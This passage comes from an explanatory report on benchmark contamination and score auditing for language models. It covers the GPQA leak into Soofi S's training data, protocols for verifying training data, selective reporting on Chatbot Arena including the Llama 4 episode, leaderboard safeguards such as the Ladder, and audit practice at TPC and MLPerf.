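The experiment probably overstates the usual effect, though. Spiesberger and colleagues duplicated 125 puzzles at once, so one training example in 20 came from the benchmark. They call this amount realistic because each puzzle had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, a rate they had estimated from MBPP, but they had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the second group also arose because the clean model got worse during training.

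### GPQA in an open training set

In July 2026, a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S and listed every dataset it used. One of the smallest, QA-base, was meant to familiarize the model with common test formats. The developers built it by rewording questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. They intended to use only the benchmarks' training sections, which are meant for practice. They repeated QA-base ten times during the second phase of pretraining.

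Shortly after the release, outsiders found that the published file also contained reworded questions from GPQA, including the Diamond set. Droste and colleagues confirmed this in a revised report and explained the cause. GPQA has no training section. Its makers published all the test questions in a single file, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default, and the software that assembled QA-base selected files by that label.

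The developers had tracked the model's GPQA Diamond score during training and seen nothing odd. It rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the second phase, without a sudden jump, while the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval rose by 18.3 points. They concluded that such slow inflation looks just like real progress.

A different comparison, with Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S, might have raised suspicion. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the original report put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. The two models were within about a point of each other on three other tests of science and general knowledge, MMLU-STEM, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could explain some of the lead. Nobody has measured how much of it came from contamination, and doing so properly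 would require repeating the second phase without the GPQA questions.

The developers withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for all the models in their comparison and published a corrected QA-base. They also checked the other 24 benchmarks and found the same mistake in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not reported scores on these three, but disclosed the problem so that others would not be misled.

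The better of the developers' two safeguards against a repeat is that the software now checks a list of which files are really training sections, which would have prevented this incident. The developers also screen the final data for word sequences that overlap with their tests, but reworded questions tend to escape this kind of search.

The Decoder reports that project participants such as Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS see the episode as evidence that openness works, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. Their point is fair, because someone had to open the file and look at the questions to discover the problem. The statistical tests that auditors can run from outside do badly on reworded questions, and the developers' own monitoring had missed them.

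A private auditor with the same access could have done it too. QA-base contains about 330 million tokens, which Spiesberger and colleagues' equipment could have embedded in roughly a quarter of an hour. But the auditor would have had to think to check a dataset that made up 0.05% of the second phase and that its makers believed was harmless. Publishing the data increases the number of people who might think to check it.

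The consortium also cited a check by one of its members, the company Ellamind, which confirmed the model's results on test data it had withheld from training. The check offers some reassurance about the model's general ability, but it was not an independent audit because Ellamind's staff helped build the model.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Few developers publish their training data, but the EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of it. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template covers the size of the data in broad ranges, the names of large public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, and general descriptions of licensed, user and synthetic data.

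California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary covers where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

These rules serve copyright holders and the general public, and they are far too coarse for a contamination audit. The EU template requires companies to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. QA-base made up about 0.01% of Soofi S's total, so it would have been more than 200 times too small to require naming.

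Naming QA-base in a summary would not have helped much either, because a summary records what the developer believes is in the data, and the makers of QA-base believed it contained only practice questions. Neither law requires a developer to search for benchmark questions or to let an outside auditor do so.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report how much of each test appeared in their training data. Of the 30 models it reviewed, only nine met this standard. The developers of four had released the training data, and those of the other five had published overlap statistics and explained their method. A published statistic gives an auditor a specific claim to check, but its accuracy depends on how well the developer searched for overlap, and outsiders cannot repeat that search without the data.

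### Is the data shown the data used?

Even if an auditor finds no contamination in the data a developer hands over, the developer could still have trained on something else. It might have given the auditor a cleaned copy, or left out one small file of worked solutions.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a protocol for checking this. The auditor could in principle repeat the entire training run and see whether the same model comes out, but that would cost as much as the original, and small hardware differences would prevent an exact match anyway. Their protocol breaks training into segments and repeats only some of them:

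1. The developer computes a hash of every item d₁ to dₙ in the dataset. It joins these hashes to a random number r of its choice and hashes the result to get a seed, s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
3. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, at the end of every segment.
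4. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
5. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights match it.
6. The auditor runs quick tests on every segment, including one that checks whether the model saw the data in the order the seed prescribes.
7. The auditor re-trains the segments that look suspicious and a random sample of the others, then compares the resulting weights with the developer's checkpoints.

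The seed prevents the developer from inventing a clean dataset afterwards. Changing one character in one item would change the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the data. The developer would then need to find a false dataset that produced the same training run, which Choi and colleagues argue is not feasible in practice. Using the seed also requires the developer to adopt the protocol before training begins, so auditors can't apply it to models trained in the ordinary way.

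The quick tests rely on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. For an item d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = (average loss on text kept out of training) − (loss on d).

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then gradually decline. If the developer claims to have used d in segment 40 but M does not rise there, the claim is probably false. The auditor samples 1% of the items in each segment and also measures the loss on comparison items. In all, this takes four loss calculations per sampled item, each using about a third as much compute as training on the item. The quick tests therefore add 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%, to the compute used for training.

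Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained in 18 segments. They spliced one transcript together from two different runs and made up the checkpoints in another, and the tests exposed both. The tests also detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment.

For re-trained segments, the auditor measures how far the new weights are from the developer's checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Some difference is normal, so the auditor must choose a tolerance. The auditor also needs hardware similar to the developer's. The researchers suggest that an auditor without it could ask the developer to repeat a segment while saving checkpoints more often, so that the auditor can check a much shorter stretch.

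### The odds of catching a small addition

The protocol is weakest against data that the developer used but did not declare, which is the kind of data contamination involves. In general, an auditor can't run the memorization test on items the developer has concealed. Undeclared data pushes the weights further than usual in the training segment that includes it, but a developer can hide this by dropping some of the declared data from the same segment. Re-training would still reveal the difference if the auditor picks the right segment.

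Suppose training has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified one. If nothing makes that segment stand out and the auditor re-trains 50 at random, the chance of catching it is 50/1,000, or 5%. In general, if the developer falsified m of N segments and the auditor checks k, the chance is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) again counts combinations. With ten falsified segments, the same 50 checks have a 40% chance of catching at least one. With 57, the chance is about 95%. To reach 95% when there is only one, the auditor would have to re-train 950 segments, which is nearly the whole run.

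Re-training 5% of Soofi S's run would take about 12,600 chip-hours, or roughly $50,000 at an illustrative $4 per chip-hour. Re-training 5% of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $5 million.

A 5% chance of getting caught might still deter a developer, but only if it expects the damage from exposure to be more than 19 times the benefit of getting away with it. A large company with a reputation to protect may expect that much damage, but a start-up that needs one good score to raise money is less likely to.

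The calculation also assumes that re-training always reveals a falsified segment, which is optimistic for benchmark questions. The smallest addition tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. Ten copies of GPQA Diamond, at 200 tokens a question, would total about 400,000 tokens, roughly one-sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues say their method would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

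Unlike most auditors, one looking for contamination knows what the concealed data would look like, and so can calculate M for the benchmark's own questions at every checkpoint and look for a jump. This is a better test than examining only the finished model, because the earlier checkpoints show how the same model did on the same questions before any exposure. It would probably work less well on reworded questions. The researchers also found that the effect seemed weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less. The GPQA questions appeared in Soofi S's training only in the second phase, and the updates were getting smaller for most of that phase.

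Auditors can improve their odds of finding contamination by re-training every fine-tuning segment and randomly sampling only the pretraining segments. Fine-tuning usually takes a small share of the computing, and a few copies of a test have the most effect there.

The protocol's largest gap is reinforcement learning. The protocol requires the order of the data to be fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data during training, so Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training. A developer could still commit to a list of problems and graders in advance, but nobody has shown that this would prevent the developer from adding others. The protocol therefore covers reasoning models less well than it covers the models of 2023.

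### Recording the training run

Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, which can tie a test result to a particular model, can also tie a model to its training data. With either, the record would cover every training step, so auditors would not need to sample segments.

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) does this with enclaves. The developer loads the dataset, the model's design and the training settings into an enclave, which trains the model and signs a statement linking all of these to the finished weights. If the developer later trained the model on anything else, its weights would no longer match the statement. The enclave can also certify facts about the dataset without revealing the data. The paper's example is the proportion of women in a dataset, but an enclave could also run an auditor's search for benchmark questions.

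An enclave could in principle cover reinforcement learning too, because it records what the software does as it runs, so the developer doesn't need to know all the data beforehand. The record would have to start from random weights or from an earlier model with its own record. Otherwise the developer could start with a model that had already been trained on the test.

Duddu and colleagues expect signing such statements to add negligible overhead for a developer that already trains inside enclaves. But their system runs on Intel's SGX enclaves, which protect programs on ordinary processors, while Soofi S needed up to 512 graphics chips working together. Connecting many enclaves securely is still an obstacle even for testing large models, and training is more demanding. No developer has published an enclave record covering the full training of a frontier model.

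A zero-knowledge proof of training would not require anyone to trust a chip maker. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), such a proof is meant to certify that a model's weights came from the declared procedure and the committed data, while keeping both the data and the weights secret. The survey rates the computing overhead as moderate to high for these proofs and low for enclaves.

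Generating such a proof for a language model would take far too long. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that needed 72 seconds to train and prove one pass of logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, over about 262,000 records with 1,024 attributes each. Training Soofi S involved roughly 300 trillion times as much arithmetic. If the time grew in proportion, the proof would take about 700 million years on the same equipment. Newer proof systems are faster and can spread the work over many machines, but they would have to be faster by an enormous factor to be practical.

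The proof would also show only that the developer used the committed dataset. Someone would still have to search that dataset for the test questions. It is relatively simple to prove that a secret dataset contains no exact copies of a question, but ruling out rewordings would also require proving that every step of the similarity search and the language model's review was done correctly.

### Trade secrets, copyright and privacy

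The protocol from Choi and colleagues requires a developer to hand over all of its training data, along with the weights and the code. The choice and proportions of that data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Choi and colleagues assume the auditor can keep them confidential. They also suggest running the audit on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would give the auditor only hashes and load the real data onto the cluster for the audit.

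Copyright can stop even a willing developer from publishing all its training data. Soofi S trained on Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million articles from German newspapers and trade magazines, and the consortium cannot share the text under its license. Droste and colleagues therefore published only totals for it. They point out that about 99% of the data is publicly available, which is exceptional. But the 1.3% of the first phase that came from Genios amounts to 300 billion tokens, about 90 times as many as the model saw from QA-base. A newspaper archive is unlikely to contain GPQA questions, but the percentage alone doesn't rule that out.

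Developers that scraped copyrighted material without a license have a stronger motive to keep their data secret, because a searchable copy would help the copyright owners sue. A more sympathetic objection is privacy, since training data can include users' conversations and other personal information that people never agreed to share with an auditor.

Despite these objections, the developer could run the auditor's software on its own premises and release only the passages that closely match a test question, with names removed. This would protect most of the secrets, but the auditor would still have to trust that the developer had loaded the right data.

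The current situation also penalizes developers for being open. Researchers found ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data and GPQA in Soofi S's because both teams let people inspect the data, while companies that publish nothing avoid such embarrassment. Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since that would give developers a reason to keep their data closed. If customers trusted scores less when the training data was undisclosed, closed developers would have more to gain from an audit.

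## Leaderboard rules against selective reporting

Even if a search of the training data finds no trace of a benchmark, the score can mislead, because the developer decides which results to publish. Suppose a company trains 27 equally good versions of a model, tests each one once and announces only the highest score. Each score is the true level plus some random error. Each version has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard errors above its true level, so the chance that all 27 do so is 0.977²⁷, or about 53%. The highest score is therefore more than two standard errors too high nearly half the time, and on average it is about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 3 points, a model whose true level is 75% would be reported, on average, at about 81%.

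An auditor's repeated runs will bring the score back down to 75% if the winning version's high score came from random variation between runs, but not if that version happened to suit these particular questions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website now called simply Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings R, under which

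P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53% of battles.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions under anonymous names and publish only the score they chose. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They could not see the private versions' final scores, so they don't know how much either company gained.

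To estimate the possible gain, they entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. Their ratings were 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each, overlap. They do, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. But a developer that publishes the best of many results benefits from such chance differences.

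The two sides disagree more seriously about how much testing several versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and the mismatch supports this. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

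A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating after n votes is about 347/√n points, so equally good versions would gain this much on average:

| Versions tested | Standard errors gained | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

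These gains are large enough to move a model past several close rivals, but not to turn a mediocre model into a leader. Versions of a model also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Picking the better version is legitimate if the developer then releases it.

Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

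### Practicing on the voters' questions

Developers whose models appear on Arena also see users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

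The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama 3.1-8B:

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
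| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how human voters would react. The objection is fair, and the experiment can't show how many rating points a developer would gain. But the win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat, which is good evidence that a model can improve at this type of test without improving overall. An auditor looking for copied questions would miss most of that effect.

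### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited the Maverick model with a rating of 1417, earned by "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

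LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could compare the answers. It said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

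heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was blunter when he left the company. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

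None of this required any contamination. The votes for the experimental model were real, but they described a model that customers could not download.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations: publish every private score, limit the number of private versions, retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose models for battles more fairly, and disclose which models the site has retired. They made the last one because they found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

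Arena has adopted some of this. Under the rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only models that the public can use and keeps a public list of retired ones. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. The April 30, 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for the test, but the newer rules don't mention this.

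Arena's rules omit the two most important recommendations, so developers may still test many versions privately and don't have to publish the scores. A developer can't stop a test of a public model once Arena has started it, but can withdraw an unreleased model at any time.

Arena relies on fresh votes to remove the resulting bias. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If the best of 27 versions starts 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones reduces the expected error to about 7 points, and adding 10,000 reduces it to 2. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to wait for 2,000 fresh votes when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are required.

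This is a sensible way to correct for luck, because new voters bring new prompts. It would not help with a fixed benchmark, where the questions stay the same, or with a model that its developer has tuned to please voters.

### How repeated tests reveal a hidden answer key

Developers can also exploit a test whose questions or answers they never see. Suppose a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions with a hidden answer key, and gets a score for each set. Most scores are close to 50%. The competitor then reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, and submits the majority answer to each question across the 200 sets. This final entry would score about 64%, although the competitor's true ability is still 50%. Each score gives a little information about the key, and the majority vote combines this information.

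A developer can do this unintentionally. Every time it keeps a change to a model because the score on a hidden test went up, it uses information from the answer key.

The organizers of the ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest, tried to prevent selective reporting by limiting teams to two submissions a week. In June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in less than six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team had submitted more than 40 times in one five-day period. The organizers explained that extra submissions could let a team pick the luckiest of many similar systems and choose research methods based on their test results. They asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months.

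The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologized, but in a letter that AIwire (2015) published, he also argued that the limit applied to each person, so a team with five authors could have submitted about 260 times. The advantage was probably small, though it could still decide a contest between nearly tied systems. On ImageNet's 100,000 test images, the best of 200 equally good systems with a 5% error rate would look at most about 0.2 points better than it is.

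### The Ladder

Instead of counting submissions, organizers can keep a second hidden test and use it once. Kaggle, the competition host, shows competitors their scores on one part of its test set throughout the contest and uses the other part to decide the final ranking. The ARC Prize Foundation's ban on repeated tests with its hidden puzzles serves the same purpose. A single-use test gives a trustworthy final score, but the public leaderboard remains vulnerable during the contest.

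Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed limiting what each score reveals. Written for scores where higher is better, their rule is:

1. The organizer chooses a step size η, such as 1 point.
2. If a new entry beats the competitor's displayed best by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

If the best score displayed is 70%, an entry that scores 70.8% leaves it unchanged, while one that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%. The competitor who submits random answers would see almost no change between entries and so would have little to combine. With a step of 1 point, the displayed score can rise at most 100 times, however many entries a competitor submits.

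Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and n test questions, the error in the Ladder's displayed best score grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of k. They proved that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2). In their experiments, a deliberate attack biased the Ladder's scores only slightly, and on real entries from a Kaggle contest the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system.

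The guarantee is much weaker for the tests used for reasoning models. With 200 submissions and 500 questions, the formula allows an error of about 22 points, ignoring constant factors. Even with ImageNet's 100,000 images, it allows an error of nearly 4 points. The method may do far better in practice, but an auditor could not cite the proof as evidence that a score on a small benchmark is accurate.

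Blum and Hardt's simplest version also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with 30 accounts would require about 30 times as many questions.

All these rules require someone other than the developer to do the grading. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own computers can repeat the test as often as it likes without anyone else knowing.

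### What a "verified" score means

Hugging Face builds leaderboards from the scores on its model pages. Anyone can submit a score for any model. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, which describes the feature as a work in progress, says that a score gets a "verified" badge only if it comes with a valid cryptographic token. The token shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing program.

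Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes the same field as showing whether a result "has been independently verified", but the token doesn't support a claim that strong. It concerns where and how the test ran, so a developer that ran its own model there might qualify without an outside evaluator. It also cannot show that the model had never seen the questions, or that the developer hadn't run the test 20 times and kept the best result.

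Few developers seem to use it. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI developer VIDRAFT examined 1,108 scores on 44 of the site's official leaderboards and found that none had the badge. VIDRAFT's count has not been independently confirmed, though anyone can repeat it through Hugging Face's public interface. VIDRAFT's models led 11 of the 44 leaderboards, so the finding also counts against the company's own results.

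Sixteen of the 44 top scores had no notes on how they were measured. VIDRAFT's lead on MMLU-Pro was 0.12 points, well within the estimated standard error of 0.42. Its score of 100 on AIME 2026 came from a majority vote over 16 attempts, while the model's average was 98.75.

Other sites use "verified" differently. On the Evaluation Cards site, according to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, the mark means that the organization submitted the result through its own account. This protects against impostors, but the score is still the developer's own claim. EvalEval also notes that a model's author on Hugging Face can close other people's submissions or hide their results, which gives the author ample opportunity for selective reporting.

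### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra wants to change what leaderboards publish. In the November 2026 article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, he argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail that travels with every score. The trail would contain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and which tasks they removed
- the unstated requirements in its tests, such as a particular function name
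- the steps taken to limit leakage, and the results of any checks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

He would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks did not meet that standard because the company did not publish its verdict on each task.

The second score is the most useful item, because a large gap between scores on the full benchmark and on its cleaner part would be an immediate warning to readers. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two coding benchmarks in which models' results on the examples most similar to public training data differed by 32% to 62.5% from their results on the least similar examples. Some of that difference may be because familiar types of problem are easier, so the second score wouldn't measure contamination exactly.

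The list mostly describes the benchmark and contains little about the developer's behavior. To prevent the best-of-27 problem, it would also need to include the number of versions and complete runs the developer tried, with all their scores. A leaderboard that does its own testing could supply this from its records. If the developer ran the tests on its own computers, an auditor would need access to the company's internal logs.

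### Rankings that survive bad scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and co-author of the Ladder paper, thinks benchmarks can be useful even when their scores are wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he observes that researchers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock them away, and still made progress.

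His explanation is that rankings can be more reliable than scores. If every model's score is ten points too high, the best model still comes first. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarizes his lab's evidence, including a comparison of ImageNet with ImageNot, a deliberately different set of images. The models' ranking carried over from one to the other, though their accuracy did not.

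Language models threaten this because each developer trains on different data, which evaluators can neither see nor control. Suppose model A would score 70% without practice for the test, but scores 80% because its training included a lot of it. Model B had no practice and scores 75%. Model A then ranks above model B, so the ranking is wrong as well as A's score.

Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. In the example, practice might raise B from 75% to 85% and leave A, which has already trained on such material, at 80%. The order would then be correct, although neither score would describe the model as sold. The paper found that rankings on one benchmark were a poor guide to rankings on another without this preparation, and that the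 preparation made them much more consistent across all 24.

Many reasoning benchmarks have no practice set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) therefore uses one example from the benchmark for training, then has each model practice on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning before the final test. This made rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA substantially more consistent. The method deliberately exposes every model to the test questions, so the scores are useful only for comparing models.

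Agreement between rankings is encouraging, but it doesn't prove them right. Equal practice corrects for differences in familiarity with a type of task, but it may not correct for memorized answers. If A's extra ten points come from remembering the answer key, practice on similar questions might add 3 points to each model's score, leaving A ahead 83% to 78%.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to see which model is better, and as a certificate that a model has reached a certain level. A company choosing between two downloadable models needs only the compass. It can prepare both models the same way and compare them, and it has little reason to pay for proof that either is uncontaminated unless it suspects that one has memorized the answers.

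A buyer whose contract requires 80% on a benchmark does need that proof, and so do a regulator whose rules apply above a certain score and anyone comparing a model with human experts. A customer choosing between closed models needs it too, because preparing the models equally means fine-tuning them, which outsiders can do only if the developers allow it.

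## Who the auditors are and what makes them trustworthy

A buyer or regulator who needs proof that a score is sound has to trust whoever supplies it. Auditing AI benchmark scores is not yet a profession. Non-profits, testing firms, government institutes and the developers themselves each do some of the work, and nobody does the rest.

### Four separate jobs

Certifying a score involves four jobs, which need different skills and different access:

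| Job | Question it answers | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test | Does the model earn this score? | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, METR, government institutes |
| Auditing the benchmark | Are the tasks fair, and have the answers leaked? | Mostly benchmark makers and developers |
| Auditing the developer | What did the model train on, and which results did the company leave out? | METR and a few others, for safety claims only |
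| Accrediting the auditors | Are they competent and independent? | Nobody |

Epoch AI is a non-profit that relies mainly on grants but has also done paid work for AI companies, including FrontierMath for OpenAI. Artificial Analysis is a business that sells subscriptions and private testing, and it says that nobody can pay for a place in its public rankings. METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from developers for evaluating their models, though they have given it free access. Governments fund CAISI and the British and Singaporean institutes. AVERI, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, mainly works out how audits should be done, but it also ran the tests in the double-blind pilot that Isaac and colleagues described.

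Companies with a stake in the outcome often do the second job. OpenAI sells models that compete on two coding benchmarks, and its audits of both produced some of the best evidence on contamination. The findings were unflattering to its own GPT-5.2, which makes them easier to believe. But a company in that position also decides which benchmarks to audit and when.

The third job requires access that outsiders seldom get. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on AVERI's launch, notes that independent auditors usually have only public APIs and can rarely examine training data or training documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given outsiders more access, but for work on safety. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, see its models' reasoning traces. Anthropic showed METR internal data in the autumn of 2026.

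Developers accept in principle that outsiders can check their claims. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, gives three purposes for third-party assessments: to confirm a developer's claims, to add an independent method and to bring in missing expertise. Certifying a benchmark score would be close to the first, but the report applies that purpose to safety claims.

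### How the database industry does it

Database companies had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they advertised speeds from tests they had designed themselves. In 1988 a group of hardware and software companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to agree on common tests. Its best-known benchmark, TPC-C, simulates a wholesaler taking orders. It reports how many orders a system handles per minute and what the system costs. A result reaches the public in five steps:

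1. The company runs the test on its own equipment, following the council's published specification.
2. It chooses an auditor from the council's certified list and pays the fee. The auditor can't have any other financial interest in the result, or have advised the company on improving it.
3. The auditor checks that the database has the right size and contents, that response times are within the limits and that the price is correct. The system also has to survive deliberate failures, such as a power cut in the middle of a run, without losing a completed order.
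4. If everything is in order, the auditor signs a letter. The company publishes it in a report that gives the hardware, software, settings and prices in enough detail for others to repeat the test.
5. Rivals have 60 days to challenge the result. A technical board looks into complaints, and the council can have the result withdrawn.

Every TPC-C result needs an audit, so nobody gets to choose which ones escape it.

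The audited company pays the auditor here, which is what critics of AI auditing worry about most. This has worked fairly well, probably because the reports' readers include competitors' engineers, who know what faults to look for and want to find them. An AI developer's rivals could not scrutinize its audits this way unless the developer published far more about its models than most do now.

The council has also dealt with something like contamination. In 1993 a consultancy, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database purely to raise its score on an earlier TPC benchmark. The council then banned "benchmark specials", meaning features with little use outside the test. To identify one, an auditor can check whether the manual describes the feature, the company supports it and an ordinary customer would turn it on.

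A model that has memorized GPQA has no such feature to find. The memorized answers are spread across billions of parameters, along with everything else the model learned in training, and the company may not know they are there.

### Spot checks at MLPerf

MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate safety prompts, also runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies submit their code and logs with their results, then spend several weeks examining each other's entries before MLCommons publishes anything.

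In each round of the benchmark for running models, the rules also provide for audits of up to two entries. MLCommons chooses one at random, drawing a company and then one of its systems. The review committee may choose the other for any reason.

The company must show that its entry followed the rules. Under a confidentiality agreement, it gives the auditor the software, the documentation and two days of access to the machine. The first day is for tests that both sides agreed on beforehand, and the second is for following up on the first day's findings. The auditor then reports any unresolved problems and recommends whether to accept the entry. A result that breaks the rules can be removed from the published table.

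Random selection alone is a weak deterrent. With 25 companies in a round, each has a 4% chance of being drawn. If a company entered 50 systems and cheated on one, the chance of drawing that system would be 0.08%. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from the rivals' review and the committee's freedom to pick an entry that looks suspicious. A similar lottery for language models would work better if the auditor checked every score the chosen company had announced for a model.

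MLPerf avoids the problem of contaminated training almost entirely. In its main division, every company runs the same reference model with the same weights and is scored on how fast its computer runs that model while meeting a required accuracy, so a model that had seen the test questions would help all the companies equally.

A company could still cheat by storing the answers to test inputs in the surrounding software. The rules forbid this, and MLCommons tests for it by repeatedly feeding the system the same input. If the system speeds up, it is probably reusing a stored answer. This test can't detect answers memorized in a model's weights, because a reasoning model does much the same computation per token whether it is reproducing a memorized answer or deriving a new one.

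### AVERI's four levels of assurance

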